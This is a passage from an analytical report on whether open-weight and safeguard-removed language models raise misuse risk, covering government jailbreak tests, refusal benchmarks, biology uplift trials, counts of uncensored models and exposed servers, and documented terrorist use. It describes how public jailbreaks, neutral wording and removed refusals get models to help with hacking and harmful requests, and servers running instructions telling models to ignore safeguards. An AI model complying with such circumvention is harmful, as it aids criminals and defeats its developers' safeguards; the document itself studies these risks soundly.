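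The 94% figure can't be compared directly with the pilot's figures, because the pilot tested how models respond to plain requests, while CAISI tested how easily a known trick gets past their training. Without the trick, DeepSeek's models might have refused many of the same requests, although the trick is widely known, so needing it is not much of an obstacle.

CAISI also works for a government that competes with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". This is a reason to be careful about what his department chooses to publish and emphasise, but a gap of 86 points is hard to explain as spin.

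The result also predates DeepSeek's V4, whose abilities CAISI tested in April 2026. The result's age matters less than it would for a closed model, because anyone who downloaded the 2025 versions can still run them, and they are no harder to jailbreak than they were then.

### GLM-5.2 and the Kimi models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives a more detailed account of refusals. Z.ai is another name for Zhipu AI, and GLM-5.2 is the predecessor of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues tested. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

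The testers wrote 30 requests about hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They sent each model the requests without a jailbreak, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both cases. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which suggests that a user who gets past a refusal this way may get a worse answer.

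The testers then gave the model ten longer jobs, each requiring it to work towards an attack on a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, with up to 300 turns per job. It never refused. These jobs lacked the openly malicious wording of the 30 requests, and CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the wording is neutral. The pilot found the same weakness when it changed a stated purpose from harm to research, and in both tests the models' responses depended more on how the user described the task than on the task itself.

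GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. So Chinese developers do not all train their models to the same standard, and the 2025 DeepSeek result is a poor guide to other developers' models.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's later Kimi K3 with all its safety training in place. Its safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks on software or carry out offensive operations. Removing the safeguards from either GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would change little for hacking tasks of this kind, because both models already attempted them.

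How well a model resists jailbreaks also depends on who is attempting them. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust against public jailbreaks, whereas Fasano and colleagues usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups tested different models with different techniques.

### Who marks the answers

In its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used language models to judge whether each answer fully complied with the request. A second measure was the number of expected keywords the answer contained.

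An answer can contain every keyword and still be wrong. CAISI says its biology benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A model that gave a detailed but false answer about a pathogen could get the worst possible safety score while posing little danger. The results on biological weapons, which alarm people most, are therefore among the hardest to interpret.

The pilot did consider accuracy on the most dangerous subjects, so its findings on those subjects deserve more weight. But Tech Against Terrorism did not say in its announcement who graded the answers or how often the graders agreed. Agreement matters most for borderline answers, which one grader might call "hedged" and another a refusal. Different graders might have found that somewhat more or less than 15% of responses warned and then complied. The organisation also wants developers to adopt its list of misuses in their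 own testing, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious.

Small sets of questions also make the results less certain. On a test with 30 hacking requests, each answer changes the compliance rate by more than three percentage points, so a difference of a few points between models means very little.

### What single questions miss

When a model refuses a request, people usually try again. They may reword the question, break it into parts or return to it after ten minutes of harmless chat. A test that stops at the first answer misses these later attempts, so Hadley's organisation treats its rates of answered requests as minimums.

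But earlier messages in a conversation can also reveal a user's criminal intent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Gizmodo reported that Claude refused practical help in 49 of 72 cases. In one of them, Claude declined to say where to buy fixed-blade knives in Dublin because the supposed boy had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school.

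An angler might ask the same question about knives. If a tester sent it alone, answering would be reasonable, and refusing would inconvenience nearly everyone who asked it. Only the sequence of questions revealed the danger. A benchmark of single questions doesn't measure whether a model notices such a pattern.

Some researchers are now building tests around whole conversations. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark in which a simulated user who is vulnerable to radicalisation talks with a chatbot, and graders score the whole conversation against a set rubric. An expert panel checks that the scenarios are accurate. Such a test can reward a model for detecting a pattern across messages, but it is slower and more expensive, and the simulated user is a program that only approximates how a troubled person would talk.

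Tests of hosted chatbots also have trouble measuring how useful the answers are. The ten services tested gave what the researchers called "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. In one example, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user asking about school violence. That was a bad failure of judgement, but it provided almost no uplift because anyone can find a campus map in seconds.

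### Does it matter whether a model is open or closed?

According to the pilot, whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer from the less safe among the models tested. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. China's MiniMax came close behind. Apart from the two altered models, two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest.

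Llama 3.1 8B, which is also open-weight, scored 97, while some closed services did very badly. In the test with the supposed schoolboys, Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. These services differ widely even though they all run on their operators' machines, which shows that keeping a model behind an operator doesn't by itself produce good refusals.

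The more common view is the opposite, that closed services typically have stronger protections than open-weight models. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested open-weight models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta with extremist requests, and its researchers took this view. CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 fit it too, since the American models refused more. But CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on, and the Chinese models as bare weights, the way a private user would run them. This is a fair comparison of what users of each would encounter, but it can't show whether the open-weight models had worse safety training or only lacked the filters.

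The pilot provides limited evidence on this point because it covered only four closed models. That is too few to say much about closed models in general, and one very good model can raise the whole group's result. A ranking that considers how helpful answers are may also favour weak models, because they can provide less help. This could partly explain why Falcon3, a family of small models, did well.

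Some open-weight developers train their models to refuse criminal requests about as well as the best closed models do, and some closed services refuse very few. How a model behaves at release depends mostly on how much effort its developer put into safety.

After that day, the difference between open and closed models becomes large, because only the operator of a closed model can still correct what users get. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse well, but it cannot correct the altered copies that people already have.

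## Trials of whether the answers help people do harm

A model that complies with every harmful request can still give no uplift. Its answers may be wrong, or they may repeat what the user already found with a search engine. Even correct and new answers may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Compliance tests don't measure any of this because nobody tries to use the answers.

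A fair trial of uplift follows the pattern of the toffee example. Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, and those without it can still use the internet, as a real plotter could. The task should resemble the hard part of a real plot, and the judges should apply a standard set beforehand, ideally without knowing which group they are judging. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reserves the term "real uplift" for cases in which an AI system improves a beginner's real-world skills, so better answers to written questions don't count.

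The main trials all concern biology. They are poor evidence about fraud or hacking, where a model can do much of the work itself.

### The 2023 hackathon

The closest test of what Harris told the Senate forum came a few weeks later. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, gave 17 people one to three hours with Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B and an altered version. The participants, who ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, posed as bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical virus. The organisers chose that virus because they thought it very unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

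The organisers told participants to be open about their intent to kill, although a real attacker would lie. The organisers wanted Meta's version to stand in for a future model with near-perfect refusals, and it almost always refused. The altered version nearly always tried to answer, often after a remark about ethics or the law.

To score the trial, the organisers privately worked out several ways of getting the virus, listed the key facts each one required, and searched the chat logs for those facts. No participant collected enough facts for any route, though one came very close. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful.

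The organisers asked the altered model for the facts that participants had missed and got all of them. They estimated that the model could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its false answers. Beginners can't do this, and the participants had wasted considerable time on invented facts and references. The 30-minute estimate therefore applies to someone who already knew what to ask and which answers to disbelieve.

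The main criticism of the hackathon is that nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. Comparing two versions of Llama 2 shows the effect of refusals, but not whether either version was better than a search engine. Because the questions were openly malicious, the version that refused was almost bound to seem less helpful. Gopal and colleagues themselves write that online resources and scientific papers contain enough information to map out several feasible routes.

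Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. People constantly ask language models about things they could look up, because a model gathers scattered material in one place and explains it simply. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they write. This is plausible, but it depends on how much more people manage with a model than without one, and the study had no group without a model to measure that. Gopal and colleagues' conclusion also extrapolates from Llama 2, a weak model, to the stronger future models that worried them more.

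### RAND's planning exercise

In a study for RAND, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 12 teams of three researchers plan a biological attack on behalf of invented groups, such as a doomsday cult. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

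Four experts in biology and four in security scored the written plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (b) and operational feasibility (o). RAND combined the two scores as √(b × o), which marks down a plan that is strong on only one measure. For example, scores of 9 and 1 combine to 3, but their average is 5.

Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and plans made without one averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. But with only 12 teams, the exercise could have missed a real benefit of up to about three-quarters of a point, by a rough calculation.

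The people on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a model. RAND added a team of people skilled at jailbreaking, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But fewer experts marked that plan, and it did not go through the formal discussion that had lowered the other scores. Judging by its chat logs, the team did well because it read academic papers diligently, and the model contributed little.

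One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. RAND's results for that model therefore partly reflect its refusals, which a model with its safeguards removed would not make.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that RAND found chatbots "do not increase the risk" of terrorists or other private groups mounting a biological attack. RAND's null result from 12 teams can't establish that, and Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. A year later, RAND published the opposite view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, but the examples don't show that a beginner could follow the guidance.

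### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence so far comes from a trial of practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

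Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for recreating a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who tested their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks.

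Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), and so did five people without them (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that its estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate with models about a quarter of the rate without them to one 2.6 times as high. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Biologists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had expected 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

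The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The people with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the later tasks, they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the estimate deserves less weight than the registered measure, but it makes a very large effect from these models unlikely. For comparison, forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from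 LLMs?* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

In some ways the participants had an easier task than a real attacker would, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they also worked under restrictions that a real attacker wouldn't face. They couldn't study between sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

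### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A common explanation for the result is that models can describe laboratory work but can't pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the model group considered the models less helpful at the end than in the second week.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the transcripts and found another cause. In a planning step done on a computer, participants had chosen materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several items, only some of which were right. Their notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the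 success rate in the practical work was 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Of the 44 failures that had looked like trouble with practical work, 27 had begun with a wrong choice.

The models had often recommended the wrong choice. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. This is reasonable, but the people who chose correctly may also have been more able, in which case 41% is too high for beginners in general.

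*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial counts against a strong version of this claim, since about 94% of participants failed the core tasks even with a laboratory provided, although five beginners succeeded without AI.

Models of the same generation helped beginners a great deal on written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although only ten people took the written tests. On many of the tests,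 the models scored higher alone than when novices used them.

Nearly 90% of the people with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. A model with its safeguards removed would have helped them little with questions like these, which had no criminal purpose attached.

### The models in these trials are old

| Study | Models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | In place in one version, removed in the other |
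| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | In place |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 | In place |
| Hong and colleagues | Mainly Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end | Companies' extra safety filters switched off |

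Only the hackathon definitely used an altered model, and it had no comparison group using only the internet. The laboratory trial is still fairly good evidence about the altered models of its time. In August 2025, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further in biology, and the altered version did about as well on outside tests as o3, one of the models in the trial. Open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, so the best of them have probably overtaken every model in the table since then.

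It is hard to run trials as fast as new models come out. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of its organisers. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. If a trial found that a closed model needed stronger safeguards, its developer could then add them. The organiser acknowledges that this plan fails for irreversible releases, which include any publication of weights. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to finish before the release.

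### "The information is already online"

Zuckerberg's reply to Harris is the most common argument against worrying about altered models. Written out in full, it depends on four claims:

1. Whatever dangerous material a model can explain is already public.
2. A person who means harm can find that material and tell which parts are right.
3. That person can use it about as well as someone with a model to help.
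4. The model doesn't change how many people try.

If all four are true, an altered model adds no risk. If any one of them fails, it may add some.

The claim that the material is public was close to true of the early models. Mouton and colleagues found that the worrying answers in their exercise mostly matched information readily available on the internet. Tech Against Terrorism found some exceptions when it compared models' answers with web searches. A bigger weakness of the claim is that people also need answers about their own situation, such as why their attempt failed, which no published page covers.

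Finding the right material is harder than people who make this argument assume. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' control group had full internet access and plenty of time, but got about 5% of the answers right. On one task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the model no longer helped. Average scores were 0.58 without a model and 0.53 with one. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants only had to read the paper, not find it, though refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected that task. If they are right, much of a model's help comes from picking out the few documents that matter. RAND's highest-scoring team did this with little help from a model, so the second claim holds for skilled readers but not for many other people.

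The claim about using the material doesn't account for error correction and tutoring. A search engine can't read someone's plan and point out the mistake in it. Zhang and colleagues found that corrections of major errors were about 37 percentage points more common in answers written with a model, though the estimate was quite uncertain. They think these corrections may account for the gains better than the model's explanations, which participants said they valued most. Tutoring is the most likely reason that people with models got further through the steps in the laboratory trial.

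Models also make errors, such as the invented references at the hackathon and the wrong materials in the laboratory. In 2025, the good and bad advice seem to have nearly cancelled out over a long practical project. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so this part of Zuckerberg's argument has probably weakened the most since he made it.

None of the trials could test whether a model leads more people to attempt harm, because the organisers recruited the participants and told them what to attempt. Within a few hours, several people at the hackathon learned that the plan would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. That might embolden a trained biologist and put off everyone else. Fafuła found that altered models expressed less doubt about their own decisions, which is a reason to worry about them emboldening people, but the finding comes from predictions about share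 prices.

The argument is therefore most convincing when a capable person uses a weak model, such as an expert using Llama 2, and much less convincing when a beginner uses a strong one.

### Efficiency or transformation

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued in the May 2026 issue of *CTC Sentinel*, a journal published at West Point, that even a useful model does no harm if the people who want to cause harm don't use it. They concluded that generative AI lets terrorists do much the same things more efficiently, such as writing propaganda, translating it and researching targets, rather than new ones. They found little evidence that it significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks.

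Their argument draws on the history of terrorist technology. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but for attacks they prefer tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and readily available. The Provisional IRA, for example, made bombs with a timer sold to remind motorists about parking. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has never shown a serious ability to use them. Terrorists took up knives and vehicles while politicians were warning about weapons of mass destruction and then about cyberattacks.

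Mouton and colleagues' figures support this. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, 36 (about one in 5,800) used a biological weapon, and the median death toll in those 36 attacks was zero.

Glazzard and his co-authors also consider the harm that alarm can do. Spending money and attention on hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for other counter-terrorism work, and fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They accept that AI could lower some barriers and don't expect terrorists to avoid using it.

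Hadley answered them in the July issue of *CTC Sentinel*. He agreed with nearly all of their reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion, calling an altered model on a private computer "close to an ideal terrorist technology". If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, he argued, such a model suits them very well. There is also no company to log its use or cut off access.

Glazzard and his co-authors suggest that fear of surveillance may be one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI, and a private altered model removes that reason.

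Hadley is less convincing about cost and simplicity. A model small enough to run on a home computer is cheap, but it knows much less than a frontier model. He concedes that a model the size of Kimi K3 is too large for home hardware, and that removing the safeguards from a model that large can make it perform worse. He expects that someone could offer such a model as a service from a country with lax rules. Its users would lose much of the privacy that made the altered model attractive, because the operator could record everything they typed.

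Other analysts take positions between the two. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, think AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, but that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time.

How much efficiency matters depends on what stops would-be attackers now. If most give up because the work is slow and confusing, a tool that only saves effort could still lead to more attacks. The laboratory trial offers a little evidence on whether models help people persist. Thirteen people with models and twelve without them dropped out or missed too many sessions, so access made no noticeable difference. But Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and gave a bonus to those who stayed to the end, incentives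 that most people plotting alone wouldn't have.

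## Counts of altered models and unprotected servers

The trials can't measure how many people choose to use altered models, and nobody can observe this directly when the models run on private computers. Researchers can instead count published model files, downloads of those files, and servers left open to the internet.

### A search for labels

Most people who share altered models use Hugging Face, where each model normally has its own page, called a repository. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for text-writing models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "roleplay". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Most accounts seemed to belong to individuals or small teams.

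This method counts models by their labels, so the true number of altered models could be higher or lower. The count may include role-play models that still refuse dangerous requests, and it misses altered models whose names don't indicate the change.

People had downloaded these models 43.1 million times, not counting 837 repositories with no download figure. For comparison, a single ordinary model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026. The altered models' total is about 1.4% of that, although the two counts cover different periods.

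Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and twenty supplied 85.8%. (The study's abstract credits the 60% to the top 5% of accounts. That would be about 65 accounts, which can't have a smaller share than the top twenty, so the figure for five accounts must be the right one.)

The most common size of altered model was about 8 billion weights, small enough to fit on a good home graphics card. The typical altered model is far smaller than the ones that most worry governments, such as Kimi K3, which is 350 times as large.

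### How often the altered models complied

Sokhansanj also sent 50 prohibited requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models answered 80.0% of them at least partly, and the unaltered models answered 19.2%.

Only a few of the 20 altered models had their own original among the five unaltered models, so the gap between the two groups partly reflects differences between model families. One unaltered DeepSeek model answered 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Tech Against Terrorism's test of Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence of the effect of removing safeguards, because it compared one model with its own altered copy.

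Some requests were for political speech that China restricts and most democracies allow, so answering them does not help criminals. Requests for harmful instructions, such as how to commit fraud, are more relevant here. Unaltered models answered almost none of these, while altered models answered more than 75%. Larger altered models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

The grading seems sound. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgments of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time. But Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family when choosing the 20 to test, so 80% may not be the average for all 8,608.

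### Following the family tree

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for uncensored models that a search for labels would miss. A model's page often lists the model it was made from and the data used to train it. If the parent model doesn't refuse requests and the data doesn't train refusal, the new model probably doesn't refuse either. The researchers started with 1,218 models they had labelled uncensored and 1,218 that had received safety training. They trained a program to infer the status of other models from their links to parent models and training data.

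The program classed 11,598 of 17,104 candidates as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of these and concluded that all were uncensored. On average, the 84 answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 models the program had classed as censored.

"Uncensored" is a broader category here than "altered", because it includes models that never had much safety training to remove. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are unmodified general-purpose models from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. They account for about 73 million downloads, or roughly 40% of the total for all 11,598 models, so that total overstates demand for altered models.

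To find out what people build with these models, Lin and colleagues collected 853 web services that advertised uncensored AI. They could confirm that 52 ran on models from their list. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 adult stories, with some offering more than one. "Adult" here covers both sexual material and dark themes such as self-harm. Two of the seven directories they searched list only adult chatbots, which partly explains why adult services were the most common.

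The researchers class adult role-play as a cybercriminal activity. Sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot is legal in many countries, though that does not extend to role-play about child sexual abuse, which journalists reported on one of these services. The ten hacking services are closer to what most people mean by cybercrime, but professionals could also use some of them to test their clients' security.

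Lin and colleagues also found 229 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models. They judged most to be benign and 14 to be malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or stories, including one that imitates Hitler and produces hate speech. They also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that were relevant. Most of the 32 advertised services, and the rest explained how to build them. These listings are much better evidence of criminal interest than the downloads, but there are very few of them.

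### From 600 models to more than 6,000

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, based on three labels for models without safeguards.

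Many of these files are copies. For January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. Other people make these copies so that the models run on ordinary computers, and three accounts made 52% of them. Deleting an original does not remove the model from circulation, because the copies are in separate accounts and on other sites.

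Makers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new program automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055, and 61% of them had published only one altered model. This fits the laboratory evidence that removing safeguards is cheap, and suggests that it now requires less skill too.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
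|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Uncensored models, including some that nobody had altered | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching a list of words | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original altered models only | 3,471 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | Over 6,000 |
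| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

These numbers rise and fall from one date to the next only because each source counted something different. Growth is visible only within a single source that used the same definition throughout, as in WYSU's two figures or 10a Labs' monthly rates.

The share of new repositories of altered models that were built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the wide availability of Alibaba's models rather than to a preference for Chinese ones.

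10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had classed only 6% of their applications as malicious, but the two studies used different definitions and methods. Two security professionals read through Lin and colleagues' applications, whereas 10a Labs relied on an AI model and did not check its classifications against human judgements. The applications 10a Labs found had about 11,600 GitHub "stars" (similar to likes) in total, an average of seven each, so most of them probably have few users.

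### Servers left open to the internet

Some people run open-weight models on servers that anyone on the internet can reach, often without a password. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 293 days of scans for servers running one popular program for hosting models. The scans found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 were persistently online and accounted for most of the observations.

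Operators can give a model standing instructions that shape all its answers. The researchers could read these instructions for about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management. The possible harms included hacking, fraud, hate speech and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

The researchers saw potentially harmful instructions on just under 2% of all the models (7.5% of a quarter). The rate could be higher or lower among the other three-quarters, whose instructions they could not see. A careful criminal might hide the instructions, while a hobbyist might not know that anyone could see them.

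SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number could be higher because the researchers could count only instructions they could see. Such instructions work like a jailbreak and leave the weights unchanged, so this figure does not count altered models.

The scans could not show who was using the servers. An owner may be running a harmless model while strangers use it to write spam at the owner's expense. SentinelLABS describes this as an opportunity for attackers, but the scans did not measure how often attackers exploit it.

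### Why a download is not a user

One person can account for many downloads. Someone who rents a new cloud computer each week may download the same model each time, and someone choosing between ten altered models may download all ten and keep one. Some downloads are automatic. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe software that, as part of its own testing, downloads a small, outdated model that has almost no real use. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day, and still call downloads "at best proxies for real usage".

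One download can also serve many people. The role-play service with the child-abuse reports had over 14,000 active users, and its operator would have needed to download each model only once. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models they studied on five sites other than Hugging Face, and these totals don't include downloads from those sites. So the 43.1 million downloads could represent far fewer people, and they leave out an unknown number of others who used the models through a service or downloaded them elsewhere.

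### Lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse

Security researchers need to study attacks to stop them, and commercial models sometimes refuse to help, as Hugging Face found this summer. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that models without safeguards can help with such research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, said police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

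Fiction and role-play probably account for more of the demand. Among the models Lin and colleagues found, the makers' descriptions mentioned adult role-play for 3,446, adult storytelling for 2,369, and offensive cybersecurity for 413. Crime novelists may also want a model that will write realistic dialogue for villains. The descriptions are advertising, so they are evidence of what makers expect people to want, not of how people use the models.

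Other people object to companies deciding what a model may say. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" makes these decisions, creating a stifling intellectual climate. This complaint is reasonable when it concerns political questions or frank medical advice. It is a weaker defence of removing safeguards, because the altered model may also help with fraud and weapons, even if the user only wanted a franker conversation. Sokhansanj suggests that developers could reduce demand for altered models by letting people adjust a model to their own values.

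*Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley's article in *CTC Sentinel*, lists cost and privacy among the good reasons to run an open-weight model. They explain less about why people choose an altered model, because an unaltered one has the same advantages.

### From downloads to offenders

Suppose someone wants to use the download count to estimate how many people have committed a crime with an altered model. The simplest formula is

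offenders = (D ÷ k) × p

where D is the number of downloads, k the average number of downloads per person, and p the share of those people who commit a crime with the model. Sokhansanj's study gives D as 43.1 million. Nobody has measured k or p, so the rest is guesswork.

If each person accounts for 100 downloads and one person in 100,000 commits a crime, there are 431,000 users and about four offenders. If each person accounts for five downloads and one in 100 commits a crime, there are 8.6 million users and about 86,000 offenders. Both estimates are based on the same download count, but the second is 20,000 times the first. A tenfold rise in downloads would make little difference to uncertainty this large.

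Even an accurate count of offenders would not measure the marginal risk or the damage. Four offenders could do more harm than 86,000 if one of the four carried out a mass-casualty attack and the 86,000 wrote spam.

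## Documented use by criminals and extremists

Download counts don't measure what share of users commit crimes. Another approach is to start with known offenders and check whether each used a closed chatbot, an open-weight model as released, or an altered model. Public accounts often don't identify the tool. When police or researchers have named one, it has usually been a mainstream chatbot, most often ChatGPT. Public evidence about altered models is much more limited and consists mainly of boasts, forum advice and advertisements.

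### More than 30 cases and 70 deaths

Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly reported terrorist, extremist and mass-violence incidents in which it says AI served as an "operational assistant". By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and had "linked" them to more than 70 deaths.

A link of this kind doesn't show that AI caused the deaths. An investigator would also need grounds for thinking that, without the tool, the attacker would have failed, killed fewer people or never tried. Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a market is busiest, then drives a car into the crowd and kills three people. All three deaths are linked to AI, although he could have learned the busiest time by visiting the market.

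The organisation announced these totals without listing the cases or giving its criteria for including them, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 11 tools were closed or whether a few large attacks account for most of the deaths.

Attackers also use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else. David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, expected AI to appear more often in terrorism investigations simply because so many people now use it in place of a search engine (*Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, 2025). He warned that analysts would have to work out whether a rise in cases reflected new terrorist methods or everyday habits. If half of all young men used chatbots, about half of young male attackers probably would too, even if the chatbots contributed nothing to the attacks.

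### A narrower count

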